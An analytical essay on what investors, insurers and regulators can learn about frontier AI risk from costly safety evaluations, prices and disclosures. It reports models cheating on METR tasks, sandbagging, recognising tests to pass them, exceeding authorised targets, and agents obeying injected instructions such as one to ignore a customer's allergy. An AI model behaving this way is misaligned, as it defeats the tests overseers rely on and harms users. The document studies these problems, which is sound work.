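# How much markets, insurers and regulators can learn about frontier AI risk when safety evaluation is costly

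## What outsiders need to know about a frontier model, and who knows it

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies run safety evaluations, which are tests or studies meant to show whether a model could cause serious harm or whether its safeguards hold. Evaluations require money, expertise and access to the model, and the developer keeps some of the results private. Investors, insurers and regulators therefore have to judge the danger largely from what the developer releases and what they can guess. How much they can learn this way is a question in the economics of information, and the hope that markets will help govern AI depends on their being able to learn a fair amount.

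Outsiders trying to infer a safety test result from OpenAI's pause in August 2026 had at least two possible explanations for it. On August 7 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. After running internal evaluations, the company expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later it announced a pause in some model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) linked this pause to the worry about Astra and reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock-market listings. OpenAI later attributed a two-week pause in certain training to the need to harden its systems after a security incident involving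 the AI platform Hugging Face. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on August 28.

Suppose an investor is deciding whether to buy into OpenAI's offering, an insurer is drafting a liability policy for the company, and a regulator is considering whether to intervene, all without having seen the test results.

### Three different quantities

Investors want to know how the result affects the firm's value. A dangerous model can bring lawsuits, fines, lost customers and a delayed release. But a model that is very good at breaking into computers is probably also very good at writing and defending software, which customers pay for, so the same alarming result could in principle raise or lower the firm's value. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could also damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Mint's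 *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Ordinary shareholders became exposed to these risks on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq at a valuation of about $2 trillion. It was the first publicly traded frontier AI company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

The insurer cares about the insured loss, which is the amount the policy obliges it to pay. That amount depends on the policy's wording as much as on the model. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that some AI policies cover only a model that the customer has declared in advance, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. The insurer's loss can differ from the firm's even in routine cases. For example, Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover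 the $1.5 billion copyright settlement it agreed to, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

The regulator has to think about harm to everyone, including people who never bought a share, a policy or a subscription. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe a market failure: many potential harms fall on third parties, and a company has less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks*, complains that Anthropic covered the risks of AI to its shareholders but left out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He wants the company to file a separate "Public Risk Statement". His description is fair, but it is less fair to criticise Anthropic for the omission,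 since a prospectus exists to tell investors what could go wrong for them.

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has an insurance policy with a limit of $1 billion, its model causes $300 billion of damage to other people, and the courts hold the firm liable for all of it. The insurer pays $1 billion. The shareholders lose the $100 billion firm but no more, because limited liability caps their losses at what they invested. The victims bear the other $199 billion. If the damage had been $600 billion, the insurer and the shareholders would have lost the same amounts. Even if traders and insurers were perfectly informed, the share price and the premium would therefore be the same in both cases, and a regulator could not use either to tell which level of damage to expect.

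### Updating on an imperfect test

A private result is an evaluation result known only to the developer and anyone it tells in confidence. A public signal is anything outsiders can observe and learn from, such as a price, a premium, a disclosure or silence. OpenAI's detailed findings on Astra were a private result, and the words "cannot rule out" were a public signal about them.

How much a signal should change someone's estimate of a danger depends on their prior, which is the probability they gave to the danger beforehand, and on the signal's precision, which is how closely it tracks the truth. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, so the prior for any one of them is 10 percent. A test raises an alarm on 70 of the dangerous models and on 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 160 alarms, 70 are right, so a developer whose model sets off the alarm should put the probability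 of danger at about 44 percent. Of the 840 clean results, 30 are for dangerous models, so a clean result lowers the probability to about 3.6 percent.

The alarm more than quadruples the probability of danger, but the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. The alarm also leaves the developer less sure than before whether the model is dangerous. A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Here it starts at 0.09, rises to about 0.25 after an alarm and falls to about 0.03 after a clean result. The average over both outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, is about 0.068, so the test removes roughly 24 percent of the uncertainty. The test can therefore be well worth running even though an alarm makes the developer less certain. A developer that has just seen an alarm might naturally say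 it "cannot rule out" danger.

More testing helps if the tests' errors are independent. In the example, two alarms would put the probability of danger at about 84 percent, and two clean results would put it at about 1.2 percent. But independence is a strong assumption. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, and a model that recognises one test may well recognise the next.

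When the unknown is an amount, such as the expected damage in dollars, economists define a signal's precision as one divided by the variance of its error. If the prior and the error both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the precision of the updated belief is the prior's precision plus the signal's. For example, if the prior and the error each have a variance of 4, the updated belief has a variance of 2. Formal models of how share prices reveal information use this kind of arithmetic, including the best-known one, by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz.

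### From the test to the public

The developer is the first to learn what a test reveals about a model's dangers. It may then tell a few people in confidence (outside evaluators, underwriters, officials) before the public finds out, if it ever does. This confidential stage can last months. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The public filing came on October 26, so the regulator's staff had a draft for almost five months before investors could read the filing.

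Developers themselves lack some knowledge about their models, rather than hiding it, because nobody runs the necessary tests. Cost is one reason, and the pace of new models is another. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Bengio and colleagues add that some tests would require the evaluator to prompt the model into dangerous work, such as steps in weapons development, and that no set of tests made before release can anticipate every use.

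Even the tests that somebody runs may be imprecise. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between how models perform in tests and how they behave in the world the "evaluation gap", and they give several causes. Models can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, which inflates their scores. In experiments, models have also done worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Safeguards are no easier to measure, since rewording a harmful request in the past tense has bypassed some of them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it makes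 judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict.

The developer may also withhold what it has learned, sometimes for decent reasons. Bengio and colleagues list intellectual property, competition and the security of the model among the reasons for keeping training data private. Disclosure laws now require developers to release some material, but developers still keep much of what they know about their own evaluations private. Suppose that, in the invented test, the developer stays silent after every clean result and after half of its alarms. The outsider then hears nothing about 920 of the 1,000 models, 65 of them dangerous, and should put the chance that any one of these is dangerous at about 7 percent. The developer would put it at 3.6 percent after a clean result and 44 percent after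 an alarm. In practice the outsider would know even less, because it would not know what share of the alarms the developer suppresses, or whether the developer ran the test at all.

Finally, the people who receive a result may not know how to interpret it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes regulators who have to rely on qualitative descriptions and competing approaches because there are no standard methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved both how to combine evaluations, usage data and incident reports into one estimate of risk, and how to present that estimate so that a decision-maker can use it without losing sight of the uncertainty. OpenAI's phrase about Astra, for example, fits a probability of 2 percent and a probability of 60 percent equally well, and an insurer would quote very different terms for those.

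### The hope that markets can help, and the doubt

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that outsiders can nonetheless use insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence to price AI risk and reward the firms that reduce it. An insurer charges a careless developer more, an auditor checks its claims, a large buyer refuses products that fail a standard, and an investor who has looked into the company's practices pays less for its shares. As an illustration of scale rather than a forecast, the paper compares 1 percent of the assets held by hedge funds, private equity, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds, about $330 billion, with the $46 million that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

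The paper describes the investor's choice with the formula RAV = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*). The risk-adjusted value of an investment is its expected return, less a penalty equal to the spread of possible returns, *σ*(*X*), times the investor's dislike of risk, *λ*. As the paper states, *E*(*X*) is a private return that leaves out harm to others unless someone explicitly includes it, so the formula measures value to the investor rather than what a regulator would need to weigh. The paper also lets *λ* vary with how much less the investor knows than the developer. *λ* may rise or fall as that gap grows, so ignorance may make investors too timid or too bold. That seems right, and it means we cannot count on a badly informed market to err on the side of caution.

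The examples that Moreira Tomei and colleagues give are encouraging up to a point. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in places prone to natural disasters, owners put on new roofs. But storms are frequent enough to give insurers a record of losses, and no such record exists for catastrophes caused by frontier models. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP lost $105 billion of its market value, or 55 percent, and Moreira Tomei and colleagues credit pressure from investors with improving its safety practices. However, BP's share price fell after the spill, and for a model like Astra a price would need to move before a catastrophe to be useful. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society, and they concede that markets cannot make informed decisions without adequate information. They propose standardised disclosure, covering for instance how much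 computing power a developer devotes to safety work, how often it runs adversarial tests on its models, and what the results are.

This doubt matters most in insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns of adverse selection in insurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. If an insurer cannot tell careful customers from careless ones, it must charge both the same price. Careful customers then find the price too high and leave, and the insurer is left with the bad risks. The differences an insurer would need to see can be large and hard to spot from outside. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar capability and age, the results varied dramatically between companies, apparently because their safeguards differed.

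*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that insurers will struggle to price the risk of a particular frontier developer, but argues that a government agency will struggle too, because virtually all the relevant expertise is in industry. Insurers can also make cover conditional on better practices without knowing the exact risk, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step, and even a crude premium might make developers face sooner the costs they tend to play down. This is a good argument against simply handing the job to a regulator, but it does not show that the public could learn much from a premium about how dangerous a given model is, even if the premium improves developers' behaviour.

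Whether prices, premiums and disclosures carry information about frontier AI risk is partly an empirical question. The evidence includes the cost and accuracy of safety evaluations, economic theory about prices and disclosure, and laboratory experiments in which people decide what to reveal and what to believe. More direct evidence comes from actual share prices, bond yields, insurance policies and published filings, and from confidential examinations in which regulators and outside evaluators see some information that the public does not.

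## What safety evaluations cost and how precise they are

Testing how safely an AI agent runs errands can cost a developer a few hundred dollars, while a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with the steps behind making a virus cost $1.9 million. Evaluation costs can include computing time, expert labour, human comparison groups, laboratory work, secure access to the model and a delay to its release. Many published cost figures come from ordinary capability tests, such as whether a model can fix a software bug, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of testing whether a model could cause serious harm.

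### What the money pays for

Computing time for a safety test can be very cheap. In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven AI agents order food, book travel and use local services, and planted attacks such as an instruction, hidden in a cake's product listing, to ignore the customer's mango allergy. Depending on the agent, between 25 and 60 percent of the attacks worked. Zheng, Luo and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 runs of each agent, or about 7,000 in all, cost $1,500 in total. That looks low. Multiplying the amount of text they say each model processed by the prices they list gives $875 for GPT-4.1 instead of the $400 they report, and $1,050 for Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of $500. With those two corrections, the total is about $2,500, or 36 cents a run.

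Capability tests with longer tasks cost more, because an agent may take dozens of steps and each step needs at least one call to the model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 prices for five capability benchmarks. Testing one frontier model once cost between $64 and $2,270, or about $0.74 to $12.50 per task. A team that is still adjusting its agent may repeat the test dozens of times.

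People also have to check the results. Annotators for Risky-Bench spent about 45 hours on 1,750 records, or about a minute and a half each. Longer tasks need much more attention. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure at METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR first works out which tools help a new model perform well, then runs every task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people review any run in which the model may have cheated, so the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR does not manage this for every notable model. By May 2026 it had not covered GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, for example.

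METR also pays software, machine learning and security professionals to attempt the same tasks, so that it can compare the model with people. At an assumed $100 an hour, one attempt at a 16-hour task would cost $1,600, so the human comparison becomes more expensive as models become able to do longer tasks. Failed attempts also cost money, but METR uses only the successful ones to estimate a task's length.

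METR (2026) gives the clearest figures for a laboratory study, a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and a METR researcher helped to lead. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants, and occupied four people for more than a year. Written tests in biology are not always cheaper. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, cost an estimated $0.4 million to build, but another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, cost $2.9 million. Developers can reuse a benchmark on new models, but it stops being useful for ruling out danger once models outperform the experts, which happens within months for most benchmarks.

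Secure access to an unreleased model mainly takes time, because the evaluator has to set up access controls and get an unfamiliar interface to work. Delay may cost the developer more than everything else combined. METR says that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment. The trial's laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and developers launched four new frontier models in that time. If a new model would bring in $5 million a day (an invented figure), an eight-week wait would postpone $280 million of revenue, almost 150 times the cost of the trial. METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year, alongside quick tests of each new model. This makes sense only if the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release and a few months of extra risk would be tolerable.

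### One model, three estimates

METR's time horizon measures capability, although METR uses it in judging the risk that people could lose control of a model. METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve for the model's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer, so the estimate has no useful upper limit. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

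Cheating was a separate problem in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In some runs, for example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours but leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives over 270 hours.

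In November 2025 METR had estimated 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top was eight times the bottom under the standard method and almost 900 times when the runs that involved cheating were excluded. METR did much the same work for both models, but its estimate for Sol was less precise because Sol was more capable and cheated more.

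METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. That judgement seems reasonable, but an insurer with only the time horizons could not have made it.

### What the laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial in which Active Site randomly gave 77 novices access to frontier AI models and the internet, and 76 others access to the internet alone. The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, with safety training but no instructions on how to do the tasks. The core sequence of tasks was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus that does not cause disease.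 The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the sequence (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

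The interval is wide because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80 percent would have required about 630 participants, four times as many as the trial had. At the trial's average cost per participant, 630 people would cost nearly $8 million, though the real figure would be lower because much of the cost is fixed.

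After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the data from all five laboratory tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. I would put less weight on an analysis chosen afterwards than on the planned one, but together the two analyses suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely.

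Cheaper tests had found that AI helped novices. When Scale Labs and its partners gave novices biology tasks on a computer, those with AI consistently beat those with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in a laboratory may lack the hands-on skill to use good advice and the knowledge to spot bad advice. Participants in both groups of their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

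According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, which could have had the same effect. The trial tested mid-2025 models with some of their safeguards switched off, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

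### Three thousand runs without a failure

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model fails dangerously in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.001, this chance falls to 5 percent when *n* reaches 2,995. The evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model fails once, the evaluator needs about 4,700 trials to show the same thing.

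Running 2,995 trials would cost about $1,100 at Risky-Bench's corrected price of 36 cents a run, or about $37,000 at $12.50, the highest price per task in Shi and colleagues' figures. Checking each run for a minute and a half would add about 75 hours of labour. A frontier developer could afford all of this.

But a model with 10 million uses a day could stay within the bound and still fail 10,000 times a day. For a catastrophic failure, the evaluator might want a bound of 1 in a million, which takes about 3 million trials. These would cost $1.1 million at the lower price and $37 million at the higher one, and would require about 75,000 hours of checking.

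The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task are not. METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a task again often reveals nothing new, so someone has to write new tasks.

Even then, the bound applies only to the kinds of use the evaluator tested and the safeguards in place at the time. When Zheng and colleagues added a safety reminder to the agents' instructions, the success rate of attacks through the user's requests fell from 20.3 to 4.6 percent. Attacks through false messages from the agents' own tools still worked 45.3 percent of the time. If a developer adds or removes such a reminder after the test, the failure rate changes and the evaluator has to start again.

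Passing a safety test may not be evidence of safety if the model can recognise that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real uses. The company initially puts the probability that the model is misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to write insecure code, at 50 percent. If a misaligned model wrote insecure code at random in 1 percent of tasks, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing every test, so a clean record would be excellent evidence of safety. But a misaligned model that recognises tests can write secure code in all 1,000 and insecure code afterwards. It is then as certain to pass as a harmless model, so a clean record leaves the probability at 50 percent. A model need not be conscious to do this,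 just as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars was not conscious when it detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions.

Tests can also understate a model's failure rate when it recognises only some of them. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. It could then fail in 1 of every 100 real uses but only 1 of every 1,000 tests. The evaluator would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support the original bound, and would have to know what share of tests the model recognises to work this out.

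There is good evidence that some models recognise some tests. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong biology answers to avoid failing a deployment check, then guessed that it was facing a test of its ethics and answered correctly. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation. These observations do not give a rate that an evaluator could use in the calculation.

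They also make good results harder to interpret. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. How much Astra's result shows depends on the number of trials, since 30 trials with no violations would rule out only rates above about 10 percent. It also depends on whether Astra behaved better or was better at recognising the test. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, and said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less.

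### Cheaper tests, and who has to pay

Some costs are falling. Shi and colleagues used past runs by other agents to train two classifiers, one to recognise runs heading for success and the other to recognise runs heading for failure. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the evaluator stops the run and records the predicted outcome. On three capability benchmarks, this saved 13 to 26 percent of the steps. The predictions were 89 to 97 percent accurate, and agents' scores changed by only one or two percentage points on average.

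That saving is useful for a team comparing coding agents, but it would not help much with the 1-in-1,000 bound, because even the best of these predictions are wrong far more often than that. The classifiers also need to learn from past runs with known outcomes, and few of those runs contain rare harms. A harmful act might also come near the end of a run, in the steps that the evaluator skips.

Cheaper computing doesn't shorten the weeks that novices spend growing cells, and it barely speeds up human review of suspicious runs. METR thinks the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them well, rather than money. It expects that studying whether AI helps teams of experts will be substantially harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

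An outsider usually pays more than the developer for the same knowledge. The developer already has the model and people who understand it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer can also learn from its own user data. The developer can run a test for what it costs to run its own computers, whereas an outsider without a special arrangement pays the retail price. The developer can also use what it learns to improve the product.

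Some evaluations require access that ordinary customers cannot buy. For its evaluation of Sol, METR received a "railfree" version of the model and access to its raw written reasoning, under a confidentiality agreement. An insurer with an ordinary account would have neither, and might mistake the model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. Even METR says it would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to check whether models are simply getting better at evading the company's monitoring.

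Outsiders can reduce the cost by sharing it. If ten insurers each ran a $1.9 million trial, they would spend $19 million to learn roughly the same thing. Developers already pool some of their spending. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Latest from the FMF* that it has funded laboratory research on novices together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. Hong and colleagues name both among the funders of their trial, in which participants could use models from three companies. But if one insurer pays for a study and the results become public, the other nine get them for free, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Investors have a similar reason to wait if they can learn from the share price what others have paid to find out.

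## Theory: how much prices reveal when information is costly

A share price reveals nothing about an evaluation that no investor has paid for, but if many investors pay, the price reveals so much that they have wasted their money. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models where a market settles between these extremes and gives a formula for how much an outsider can learn from the price. The model also has some surprising consequences for disclosure.

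### Who pays, and what everyone else learns

Traders in the model divide their money between a safe asset and a share that pays *u* = *θ* + *ε*, where *θ* and *ε* are independent and normally distributed. Any trader can learn *θ* by paying a cost *c*, but nobody can learn *ε* until the payoff arrives. For a frontier developer, *θ* might be the effect on the firm's value of whatever a good safety evaluation would find, while *ε* might include the effects of next year's court rulings and competitors' products.

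Traders who have paid for information buy more of the share when *θ* is high and less when it is low, which moves the price. Traders who have not paid try to infer *θ* from the price. They cannot do so exactly because the price also moves with noise trading, which is buying and selling for reasons unrelated to information about an asset's value. The model represents noise trading as random changes in the supply of shares. When the price falls, a trader who has not paid cannot tell whether others have discovered something bad or a pension fund has sold shares to raise cash.

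The share of traders who pay then adjusts until paying and not paying are equally good. If paying is better, more traders pay, their orders move the price more, and everyone else can more easily infer *θ*, which reduces the advantage of paying.

Without noise trading, the model has no equilibrium as long as *c* is not too high. If even a few traders pay for information, the price reveals *θ* exactly, so each of them would do better to keep the money and read the price. If nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and a trader could profit by paying. Grossman and Stiglitz were arguing against the idea that prices fully reflect all available information. They concluded that this can be true only if information is free, and that markets matter as a way of spreading information only when it is costly.

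### Why anyone trades with a better-informed person

Noise trading also gives informed traders somebody to trade with. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proved the no-trade theorem, which describes what happens without it. Suppose that traders have already shared out their risks as well as they can and agree on how to interpret evidence, and that each then receives some private information. Suppose also that it is common knowledge that everyone finds a proposed trade acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Then nobody gains from the trade, and traders who dislike risk will not make it. Their only reason left to trade is the hope of winning a bet, and the other side's willingness to take the bet is a reason to decline it.

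Milgrom and Stokey give an example with two traders, here called Ann and Ben. Ben pays Ann a dollar if an event happens, and she pays him a dollar if it does not. A clue to the event takes one of five values, with these probabilities:

| Clue | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann can tell only which of the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the clue. Ben can tell only which of {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} contains it. If the clue is 3, Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks the event is two-thirds likely. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks the event is one-third likely, and both of them like the bet.

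But Ben would refuse if the clue were 1. So if Ann saw "1 or 2" and Ben accepted, she would know that the clue was 2 and that she would probably lose. She therefore refuses whenever she sees "1 or 2". She also refuses when she sees 5, so by the same reasoning Ben refuses whenever he sees "4 or 5". When the clue is 3, Ann therefore knows that Ben could accept at 3 but not at 4, and Ben knows that Ann could accept at 3 but not at 2. The odds at 3 are even, so if Ann and Ben dislike risk at all, they both decline.

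In this setting private information is worthless to its owner, so nobody would pay for an evaluation in order to trade on it. Yet Milgrom and Stokey prove that there is an equilibrium in which price changes reveal everything the traders collectively know, even though no shares are traded. They admit that this does not explain how the information gets into the price, and say that only a model of how prices form could. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that Milgrom and Stokey have already assumed the answer, because their traders can all calculate the equilibrium price. That objection seems right, and it is a good reason not to expect fully revealing prices in practice.

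The no-trade theorem does not apply when there are noise traders. Some of them sell because they need cash, so a buyer need not treat every offer as bad news. Informed traders profit at the expense of noise traders, and those profits pay for the informed traders' research. If well-informed professionals owned all of a developer's shares, they would have little to gain from evaluating its models.

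### How much the price leaves out

Grossman and Stiglitz assume that every trader has the same risk aversion, *a*, regardless of wealth. Its inverse, 1/*a*, is the trader's risk tolerance, which is easier to think about because it is an amount of money. As a rule of thumb, a trader with a risk tolerance of $10 million would be barely willing to accept a 50–50 bet to win $10 million or lose $5 million.

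Let *L* be the variance of the learnable part, *U* the variance of the unlearnable part, and *R* the learnable variance that remains after a trader has seen the price. A trader who has paid faces a variance of *U*, and one who has not faces *U* + *R*. Grossman and Stiglitz's results imply that knowing *θ* is worth as much to a trader as a certain payment of

(1/2*a*) × ln[(*U* + *R*)/*U*].

When paying and not paying are equally good, this equals *c*. Rearranging gives

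*R* = *U*(e^(2*ac*) − 1).

Dividing by *L*, and writing *n* for the ratio *L*/*U*, gives the share of the learnable part that the price does not reveal:

unrevealed share = (e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*.

Price informativeness, the share of learnable uncertainty that observing the price removes, is one minus this. The formula holds when some traders pay for information and others do not.

Suppose the learnable and unlearnable variances are equal, so *n* is 1, and an evaluation costs $1.9 million, as much as Active Site's laboratory trial. Suppose also that the evaluation reveals *θ* exactly, which that trial was far from doing. If traders have a risk tolerance of $38 million, *ac* is 0.05 and the price reveals about 89 percent of the learnable variance. If their risk tolerance is $9.5 million, *ac* is 0.2 and the price reveals about 51 percent. If their risk tolerance is below about $5.5 million, *ac*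 is above about 0.35, so nobody pays for the evaluation and the price reveals nothing.

For a rare catastrophe, however, *n* would be far smaller than 1. Suppose a share will be worth $100, or nothing if the developer's model causes a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is either 1 percent or 3 percent, with equal probability, and an evaluation would show which. The expected payoff is then $99 or $97, so the learnable variance is only 1. Once a trader knows the chance of catastrophe, the remaining variance averages 195. This makes *n* about 0.005, and nobody pays for an evaluation unless *ac* is below about 0.0026. At $1.9 million per evaluation, a trader would need a risk tolerance of roughly $740 million for one to be worth buying.

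That figure is only a rough guide, because an all-or-nothing payoff isn't normally distributed. It also leaves out every other risk to the business, which would make *n* even smaller. A regulator would care a lot whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 percent or 3 percent, but the difference is worth only about 2 percent of the share price, so few traders would spend much to find out which is right.

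The amount of noise trading does not appear in the formula. More noise makes it harder to infer *θ* from the price, but it also makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it, and in Grossman and Stiglitz's model the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose that *n* is 1, *ac* is 0.2 and 20 percent of traders pay. If the standard deviation of noise trading doubles, 40 percent pay and the price still reveals 51 percent of the learnable part. If it rises to five times its original level, everyone pays. Beyond that point no more traders can start paying, so further noise makes the price less informative. At ten times the original level, the price reveals only about 21 percent of the learnable part.

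If noise trading instead shrinks towards zero, the share of traders who pay for information and the volume of trade also shrink towards zero, but the price still reveals 51 percent until the market closes for lack of trade. Heavy trading in a developer's shares is therefore not, by itself, good evidence that the price is well informed.

### Disclosure can displace research

The formula for *R* does not contain *L*, the learnable variance that traders started with. Traders end up equally uncertain however much they knew beforehand, as long as some of them still pay for research. A developer can therefore publish real information about its models and leave outsiders no better informed.

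For example, let the learnable and unlearnable variances both be 100, with *ac* at 0.2. An outsider who sees the price is left with 49 of the learnable variance. Suppose the developer then publishes a summary of its evaluations, which reduces the learnable variance from 100 to 70 before anyone trades. Research becomes less profitable, so the share of traders who pay for it falls from 20 percent to about 15 percent. The price now reveals only 30 percent of the remaining 70, which again leaves 49. Some traders have saved the cost of an evaluation, but an outsider who reads both the summary and the price knows no more than before. Economists call this crowding out. If the summary had reduced the learnable variance to 40, all private research would have stopped. The variance left for outsiders would then have fallen by 9, from 49 to 40, even though the summary removed 60.

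A developer's disclosures can crowd out private research only if traders would otherwise have done some. In the catastrophe example, few or no traders would have paid for an evaluation, so outsiders would get the full benefit of anything the developer published.

If the developer publishes information that no outsider could have bought, such as records of how its models behave inside the company, total uncertainty can fall by more than the amount the publication removes directly. Suppose publication reduces the unlearnable variance from 100 to 80. Traders then face less risk and trade more heavily on what they have learned, so the learnable variance that remains after seeing the price falls from 49 to 39. Total uncertainty falls from 149 to 119, a drop of 30, of which the published information directly accounts for 20.

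Cheaper evaluation also makes the price more informative. If the cost halves, so that *ac* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the share of learnable variance that the price does not reveal falls from 49 percent to 22 percent. A developer might therefore inform the public more by giving outside researchers cheap access for testing than by publishing a summary of what those researchers could have found themselves.

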